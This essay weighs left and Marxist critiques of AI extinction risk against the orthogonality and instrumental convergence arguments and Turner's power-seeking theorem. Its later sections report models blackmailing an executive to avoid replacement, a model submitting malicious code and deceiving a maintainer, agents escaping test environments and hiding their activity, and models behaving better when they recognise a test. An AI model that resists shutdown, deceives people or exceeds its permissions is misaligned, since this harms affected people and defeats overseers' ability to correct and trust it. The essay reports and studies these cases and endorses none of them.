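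Extinction does not dominate when people can choose among many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. The five-year limit excludes much of what people who fear extinction have in mind, but the spread of answers still shows little agreement among the experts.

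Experts who know the arguments for extinction risk also seem to worry more about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main ideas behind the fear. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry more, or people who already worry might be more likely to look them up.

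O'Sullivan is therefore right that there is no scientific consensus, but wrong to suggest that the fear comes only from "particular corridors of power". Some of the highest estimates come from people well below the top of AI companies. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

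### Companies that warn and companies that lobby

If executives believed their warnings, we would expect them to support laws to address the danger. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models. The next month TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous".

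The clearest test was California's 2024 bill SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to plan how to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

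O'Sullivan can explain much of this, because a company that wants the public to trust it as a guardian would warn of the danger and resist anyone else's control over it. A common version of the theory is less successful. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) says that the leading firms use the threat of extinction for "regulatory capture", which means getting regulators to serve their interests, for instance through rules that keep out competitors. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal would fit that, but OpenAI fought SB 1047, which would have burdened the largest companies and spared most newcomers.

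Not all the companies with the most to gain from frightening people try to do so. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has repeatedly attacked "doomer" talk, although his company has profited more from the boom than any other. Nick Clegg dismissed the warnings as speculative while he ran Meta's public affairs. Governments also lost interest. Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, but at a later summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Investment kept rising that year without official talk of catastrophe to support it.

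Some people who warned about AI gave something up to do so. Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly so that he could criticise the technology freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Swoboda and colleagues cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive contracts to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that wanted as much alarm as possible would be unlikely to do that. But leaving can also pay well. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company devoted to safe superintelligence, and within a year investors valued the company at about $30 billion.

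In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. They had been willing to call extinction a priority, but not to accept a ban on their main project. Their 2026 proposals went further than the 2023 statement, but came only after an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox. Theories of self-interest can explain why the companies wanted to design the limits themselves, but they less easily explain why OpenAI decided to pause its own training first.

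### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo complained in *Nature* in 2016 that fears about a distant future were drawing attention away from the systems already in use. The journal's editors made the same complaint in June 2023, and Demos (2026) directed it at billionaires who worry about superintelligence while poverty and climate change go unaddressed, in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*. The claim that these fears draw attention away from present problems can be tested by experiment, unlike most claims in this debate.

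Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes. In two of the experiments, they rated separately how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

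People who read headlines about catastrophe rated AI's capacity to cause one 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first study, and 0.25 points higher in the third. They also rated its capacity to cause present harms higher, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. The only result in the critics' favour came from the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

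These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. They do not measure the effects of years of coverage, or how ministers and foundations divide their time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individual opinion from the agendas of institutions.

The evidence on institutions is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan cites the same order for the opposite view, because it placed its strictest duties on developers of the largest future models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, ending its protections against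 both bias and catastrophe.

The critics have better evidence from Britain. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals protested that the 2023 summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers were more concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and crime than with extinction, but they did set aside bias, a present harm, in favour of what they called the most serious risks.

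Warnings about extinction are also a poor way to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and extinction did worst of all the themes. According to the essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 also found that these warnings did the least to make people willing to act. This suggests a better argument for the critics, that a company expecting protests might prefer people to discuss extinction because they are more likely to organise over their jobs or their children's mental health. Nobody has produced evidence that a company chose its message for that reason.

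### When the motive matters

Explaining why a belief spread does not settle whether it is true, but it can lower our confidence in the belief if people would have said the same thing either way. Suppose a company head would be 80% likely to warn of extinction whether or not the danger were real. The warning would then give us no reason to change our estimate of the danger. An employee who stands to lose money by speaking out might be 40% likely to do so if the danger were real and 10% likely if it were not. That warning would multiply the odds by four, so someone who had put the danger at 5% should raise it to about 17%. Huang's reassurances deserve the same scepticism as Altman's warnings, since Nvidia would suffer from a slowdown. But a speaker's motives matter much less when we can check the argument ourselves than when we have to take the speaker's word for it.

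## What do the arguments from orthogonality and instrumental convergence claim?

Most arguments that AI could wipe out humanity start from two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have aims that people would find pointless or terrible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Both could be true regardless of who owns the machines or profits from the warnings, so critics, including Marxists, have to answer them on their merits.

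### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro asks us to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this. The robot only has to work out what would keep it from playing, and need not fear death or dislike people.

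*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may still find a way to counteract them.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, objects that a program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. This is right about AlphaZero, which considers only board moves, none of which would keep its computer running. The objection is less reassuring about a current AI agent that can send email, write programs and use the web, because its possible actions include some that affect the people in charge of it.

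### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could use this skill to cure cancer or to count grains of sand. Bostrom draws some support for the orthogonality thesis from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but says the thesis does not depend on it.

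One of Bostrom's examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be excellent at planning, and that to predict what a system will do, we need to know how well it plans, not whether its goals are reasonable.

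The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Bostrom writes that almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" be combined with almost any final goal, and the legal philosopher John Danaher notes the same limit in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014). Similarly, a bank guard could have any mixture of strength and honesty, but the bank cannot infer from this how many of its guards are thieves.

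Bostrom makes a separate claim about likelihood, that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That was a reasonable guess in 2012. Developers now start with models trained on human writing, which contain a lot of information about human values before anyone gives them a task. This information doesn't ensure that a model will share those values, but the claim that systems with alien goals are easier to build needs new support.

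Neither thesis requires a machine to be conscious. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states. Those papers can fairly be criticised for this, but the criticism does not affect Bostrom's argument, because he assumes only that the system plans well.

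His version of instrumental convergence lists five subgoals: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips can expect to make fewer if someone changes that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using more resources to check its count, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about.

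Bostrom also gives exceptions. An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may not gain from expanding. Whether a technology is better depends on whose goals it serves. His example is the Luddite weavers, who may have had good reasons to oppose power looms, which made cloth more cheaply but made their skills worthless.

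### What else the conclusion needs

The two theses do not by themselves imply that AI will destroy anyone. A fuller version of the argument has five premises:

1. Nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal (orthogonality).
2. For a wide range of final goals, survival, resources and power are useful (instrumental convergence).
3. People will build systems that pursue goals over long periods and are capable enough to overpower humanity.
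4. Some of these systems will have goals that miss what people want, by so much that disempowering humanity would serve them.
5. People will fail to notice or correct this in time.

If all five are true, humanity could permanently lose control of its future or die out. The last three are claims about engineering and politics, so reasoning about possible minds cannot establish them.

People commonly give two reasons for expecting an AI system's goals to go wrong. First, developers may reward something slightly different from what they want. In one experiment, an agent that lost reward for every dry tomato it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Second, a system can learn a goal that only works in training. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it was put somewhere with plenty of keys. Both examples come from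 Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). They show that the problem occurs in very simple systems, but harming people would not have helped either agent achieve its goal.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, put numbers on a similar argument in 2021. He gave a 65% chance that powerful, goal-directed AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to build it. He gave a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones. If so, he thought it 65% likely that some misaligned systems would seek power in damaging ways, 40% likely that this would end in the complete disempowerment of humanity, and 95% likely that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The product of these is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more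 than 10%. These are one person's judgements, and the result depends heavily on premises beyond the two theses. For example, it would double if the chance that alignment is much harder were 80% instead of 40%.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed part of the argument mathematically. They describe the world as a set of states, each giving the agent some reward, and actions that lead from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

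Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. We draw a reward for each of the four end states independently and at random from the same range. An agent that cares about the long run will head for the state with the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

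Rearranging fixed rewards gives the same result. The rewards 1, 2, 5 and 9 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The off state gets the 9 in six of these, so the agent should let itself be switched off in those six and stay on in the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that, in a small environment of this kind, staying on is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any reward function. The earlier paper had proved this for at least half.

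The proportion rises with the number of states. In the simple example, it is n/(n + 1) when n end states require staying on. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for the video game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

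Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives later rewards, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move freely between two states, or stay in either, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

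The example assumes that the agent finds the best policy, looks far ahead and can prevent the shutdown. It also assumes that nobody influenced the rewards, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. Suppose designers fix the reward for being switched off at 0.9 and the other three rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Staying on is then best only if at least one of the three exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With 20 other states instead of three, the probability rises to 88%. Designers can thus do a lot to make shutdown acceptable, but an agent with many independent options could still find a better one.

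The theorem shows that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but it does not show that the agent would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. They add that they have not yet worked out mathematically whether or when a power-seeking agent would take power from others.

### Two senses of intelligence

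Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders predict that machines will overtake us in general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth pursuing. But when they say that a superintelligence might want only paperclips, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon think that a machine with general intelligence could question its goal, while one with only instrumental intelligence might never become capable enough to escape our control.

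Bostrom's definition suggests a reply: use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. A machine like the one Good described could be dangerous even if philosophers refused to call it intelligent. It might also be able to reflect on its goal and keep it, just as a con artist can understand why fraud is wrong and carry on. Müller and Cannon's objection does count against anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would keep the same simple goal forever, but a machine that revised its goals would not necessarily choose ones that suited us.

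### How strong is the convergence?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence by asking what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he found that they would tend to leave less to chance, keep their present desires and prefer choices that left them more options later. He did not find a general tendency to gather resources or improve themselves, and he concluded that the result gives at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer other agents to interact with.

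Gallow's argument is a good reason not to conclude from rationality alone that AI will cause catastrophe. But companies want agents that can run a business or win a contract, and money and computing power are plainly useful for those goals. The case for power-seeking is therefore stronger for commercially useful agents than for agents with random goals, but it depends on facts about the agents and how developers train them.

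Thorstad thinks an agent may have good reason not to seek power even when power would be useful to it. He has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For AI to cause a catastrophe, it must want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. The fact that power helps with most goals does not establish that AI is likely to want it that much.

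He also objects to Turner and colleagues' theorem. Suppose we replace the single off state in the earlier example with nine harmless states in which the program only counts sheep and which it can never leave. There are now 12 end states, and the best one is a sheep-counting state in nine cases out of 12. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, we could make AI safe by offering it this "Dreamland". But if a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same, we can't predict its behaviour by counting states.

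A defender can reply that the states an agent can reach by staying on differ in ways that matter to many goals. The agent might make paperclips in one state and cure cancer in another, but it can do neither while counting sheep. This is plausible, but it depends on what the agent wants, which is Thorstad's point. Counting the possible reward functions does not show how likely training is to produce any of them. Similarly, there are many cruel preferences Thorstad might have had, but he does not think this made him likely to enjoy robbing old ladies.

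For the same reason, Thorstad expects language models to avoid crude mistakes about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research, a plan the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used to illustrate the danger of such an aim. The answer shows that the model could identify the plan as wrong, but not that a model would act on such knowledge when it has a difficult task to finish. Researchers have since obtained evidence about how models act in that situation.

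### What models did in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models in simulated companies. When a model was about to be replaced, or its instructions conflicted with the company's plans, models from every developer sometimes acted to harm the company, for example by blackmailing an executive. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had left the models few other ways to meet their goals, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in ordinary use.

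These results fit the prediction that systems will resist replacement, but the models might be imitating stories instead of reasoning about what would serve their goals. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. The executive is blackmailed in either case, but we would expect the same behaviour from a system trained without such stories only if the models were reasoning about their goals.

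A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 affected real people. AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

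AISI concluded that the model did these things to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Omohundro argued that a harmless goal can lead to harm in this way. But some of the instructions were faulty and made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which may have pushed the model towards illegitimate ones. The faulty instructions can't fully explain its behaviour, because it also attacked in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task legitimately.

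The model might also have believed that the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were not real, but its grounds were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. This weakens Thorstad's case, because a model's correct answer to a moral question did not reliably predict how it would act.

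Anthropic has also reported less serious behaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, it said Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Fortune reported that one model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

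Such cases seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had tested whether four leading models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

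The incidents are good evidence that current systems sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers did not intend and that people would object to. This supports part of premise 4, but the behaviour was far less serious than an attempt to disempower humanity. In the AISI test, the models were trying to solve a puzzle, and none tried to break out of the closed environment that separated them from the institute's other systems. Correction also worked, since AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The rate of misconduct in such tests cannot be converted into a probability of extinction, because extinction would also require far more capable systems and a failure to stop them.

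But AISI warned that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only people's alertness had stopped them. Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI repeated the scenario, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If it came from awareness, a model could pass the test and developers still wouldn't know how it would behave in real use.

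## Do left and Marxist critics answer these arguments?

To refute the case for existential risk, a critic has to show that at least one of its five premises is false or very unlikely. Some critics on the left write about AI's history or its present harms and don't address the forecast, while others deny that AI could ever act for itself. Another group says that the idea of a runaway machine is really a description of capitalism. A few socialist writers accept that the danger may be real and ask what the left should do about it.

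### Histories and present harms

The description of *The Eye of the Master* on Pasquinelli's website calls it "pure fantasy" that AI may one day become autonomous or "sentient". It says that algorithms have always imitated social relations and the organisation of labour, and that "their purpose remains blind automation".

"Autonomous" can mean that a machine has an inner life, that it runs with no human labour behind it, or just that it works for hours without instructions. Pasquinelli's history is about the human labour behind machines, but the arguments from orthogonality and instrumental convergence require only a system that can pursue a goal for a long time by itself. Today's AI agents already do this to some extent. "Blind automation" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Omohundro's chess robot is blind in this sense too, carrying out its purpose without evaluating whether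 it should.

"Pure fantasy" is a prediction about AI's risks, and the book's account of where the design came from cannot support it. One can still defend the book as a history, which does not need a risk assessment. Someone who traces the steam engine back to the work of miners and mill hands need not predict when a boiler will burst.

The same defence applies to most of Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which describes an industry. She complains that people who fear superintelligence forget who builds and owns the machines, and this is true of some of them. But a person can remember who owns the machines and still expect a capable agent to resist being shut down.

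Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) sets the question aside more openly. Branko Marcetic does not deny that a superintelligent AI might threaten humanity, but he thinks the debate largely misses the point because AI is already dangerous through its mistakes. His main example, taken from CNN, is an American special operations analyst who used a chatbot in spring 2026 to prepare a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials checked the report and called off the operation.

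A war between nuclear powers could itself be an existential catastrophe, so Marcetic has identified a way for one to happen without highly capable AI. This does not make a catastrophe caused by highly capable AI less likely. Armed forces that act on a weak system's output without checking it may well fail to notice when a stronger system goes wrong, as the fifth premise implies.

### Can a word predictor be dangerous?

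The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of existential risk is a scam and that AI is only elaborate autocomplete. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) calls them perhaps the most vocal critics who regard warnings of existential risk as "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology, coined that term in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it.

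Several magazines on the left have taken up their view, though it is not specifically Marxist. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans, in *The left is missing out on AI* (Transformer, February 2026), quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which all describe language models as machines that rearrange or predict text without understanding it. In autumn 2025, *n+1* also predicted that the technology's progress would stall.

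Bender argues that training a model only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Kagan-Kans objects that the words "in principle" mean no improvement in what models do could count as evidence against the claim. He calls it a philosophical definition, not a description of the technology. Even if the claim is correct, it would not weaken the case for existential risk, because that case concerns what a system does, and a chess program can capture a queen without attaching any meaning to the word.

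If calling such systems "autocomplete" is instead a forecast that they cannot solve new problems or carry out long plans, it does contradict the third premise, but events in 2026 refuted it. OpenAI's model proved conjectures that experts had worked on for decades, and in the British test Mythos 5 pursued a deception over many steps.

Neither achievement shows that AI could overpower humanity. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, as Phillips reports, the left-wing magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked on X how AI would kill everyone, and whether a robot was supposed to brew a virus in a hidden laboratory. An AI would not need a robot, since it could pay people to do the work or trick them into it. People who fear AI often reply that you can be sure a strong chess program will beat you even if you can't predict its moves. But we know how strong chess programs are because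 they have played thousands of games under fixed rules. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to take over a country, so Robinson is right to ask for more detail.

### The quarrel over "AI denial"

Kagan-Kans compares the left's attitude to AI with conservative arguments about the climate. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how the molecule absorbs heat. He thinks the statement "it only predicts the next word" misleads people in the same way. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman makes a similar comparison in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, where he writes that climate denial used to be a problem of the right and "AI denial" is now a problem of the left.

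Emily Bender (2026) had already rejected the label in January, writing in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* that it was an attempt to dismiss opponents of AI by portraying them as frightened or badly informed. The title of Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* sums up another reply.

*Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* answers Kagan-Kans directly. It points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centres, and to the 2023 strikes, in which actors and screenwriters won wide support for their demand that studios not use AI to undermine their jobs. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, finds a rebuttal by the journalist Brian Merchant persuasive but still mostly agrees that the left risks losing the argument.

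The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kagan-Kans asks whether the left understands the technology, and his opponents answer that the public shares the left's concerns. A movement can stop a data centre without a view on what goals a model will learn. Doing so might even reduce the danger, since a company with fewer chips will take longer to build a more capable system.

Kagan-Kans also finds a contradiction in the idea that employers are replacing workers with something that cannot do their jobs. But a machine that does a job badly can still replace a worker if customers will accept a worse service at a lower price. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, the linguist Hagen Blix and a co-author who writes as Ingeborg Glimmer make a related criticism from inside the left. They think calling AI a con "falls woefully short" when an AI jobs crisis is already under way and the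 American government is using AI tools to help revoke people's visas.

Olivier Jutel, a media scholar at the University of Otago in New Zealand, takes the opposite position. *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble* (Jutel, 2026) called the AI industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources" built on monopolising all human intellectual and creative work. A week later, *Why large language models are an economic dead end* (Jutel, 2026) said that software developers who use AI are 19% slower. That figure matches a July 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The trial was careful, but it tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their own code extremely well, so by July 2026 it was a poor guide to what current agents could do.

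Some left critics still talk of hype despite such evidence. On 29 October 2026, three weeks after OpenAI released its 372 results, Smith's *In the crosshairs of AI* began a series of interviews for the socialist magazine *International Viewpoint*. The first instalment was about the financial and existential "hype" around AI.

### The review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues question the fear of AI more systematically. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 items on existential risk from AI. Removing duplicates and irrelevant or unsuitable papers left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They conclude that the futures in these papers are mostly "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

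Their criticism of the numbers is persuasive. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another speculated that language-model agents could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Estimates this far apart can't all be measurements of the same thing. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesswork look objective and turn their authors into "experts". Carlsmith's 5% is open to the same suspicion, although he set out each judgement so that readers could substitute their own.

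They also found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics on which AI depends. One exception was a paper by Thorstad, who argued that AI cannot keep improving itself at an accelerating rate because shrinking transistors and finding new ideas both get harder. This is a good objection to forecasts of a sudden "intelligence explosion", but the five premises do not require one, since a system that became dangerous gradually would also satisfy them.

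The review is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. The danger could be real even if the papers arguing for it are weak, and the search left out blogs, books and commentaries, where most of the debate takes place. Bareis and colleagues write that these futures can be neither proved nor disproved. That is true of extinction, which nobody could observe and report, but researchers can now test parts of the argument. After the review's search ended, for example, they tested whether models would blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced.

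They are plainly mistaken about American politics when they say that Vice-President J.D. Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of policymaking. Andreessen named "existential risk" as an enemy of progress in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, and Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety. Rich and powerful men have both promoted and attacked the fear of AI.

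### Capital as the runaway machine

In one paper in the review, Leggett applies the fear of superintelligence to the economy. Leggett writes that we have already created "a corporate market machine" that can manipulate individuals better than any human could, and that we have given it the "single, overarching goal of obtaining a return to capital".

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of this argument in his 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries, keeps improving itself and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because the companies they worked for pursued growth in the same way. He wrote that when they tried to imagine superintelligence, they came up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

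This may well explain why the story appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but it fails as an objection to the two theses, because the comparison only works if both are true of companies. Orthogonality is true of a tobacco company if it can employ brilliant chemists, lawyers and psychologists and still aim only to sell more cigarettes. Instrumental convergence is true of a tobacco company and a vaccine manufacturer if they make very different products but both want cash, friendly laws and protection from anyone who might close them down.

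Marx described capital in similar terms, writing in *Capital* that it disregards its workers' health and length of life except "under compulsion from society". His view gives little reason to feel safer now that capitalist firms are building machines that pursue goals of their own.

Chiang added that the strawberry-picker lacks "insight", the ability to recognise one's own condition, and that corporations lack it too. Müller and Cannon later raised a related doubt about whether a truly intelligent machine could fail to question its goal. The example of corporations suggests that it could, since tobacco companies have gone on selling cigarettes even though many people inside them knew the harm cigarettes do.

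The comparison also has limits. Companies need customers, and they depend on workers who may refuse to carry out their plans, strike or talk to the press. Governments can fine companies, take away their licences or nationalise them, and a law like the Factory Acts can change what every firm in an industry does. These restraints help explain why we have lived with corporations for so long.

An AI system could escape some of the limits on corporations. A model can be copied, and its copies would not join a union unless their training led them to. The system would need people only until it could run power stations and chip factories without them. *Inhuman Power* argues that capital itself could stop needing people, which makes the comparison more disturbing. If so, the same automation that made the AI dangerous would also remove the most important limit on corporations.

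### Socialists who take the danger seriously

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this connection in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, his cover story for *Jacobin*'s winter 2024 issue, for which he interviewed or corresponded with about three dozen people. He explains instrumental convergence with Stephen Hawking's example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric scheme, who may flood an anthill without hating ants. He also argues that an obedient AGI would be an employer's ideal worker because it would have no wages, breaks or union. Any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would therefore probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and switching it off might be harder than switching off the New York Stock Exchange.

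This gives a reason to expect the fifth premise to be true, which the technical arguments often lack. Omohundro's robot has to stop people from unplugging it, whereas in Lovely's account an AI may not have to do anything, because its owners will protect it.

Phillips wrote his essay in September 2026, also for Jacobin, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left their test environment, worked together and tried to hide their activity while hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that some of their models had also escaped containment. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game that the industry had played for over a decade. Phillips answers with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which false alarms make people less willing to respond but the wolf turns out to be real.

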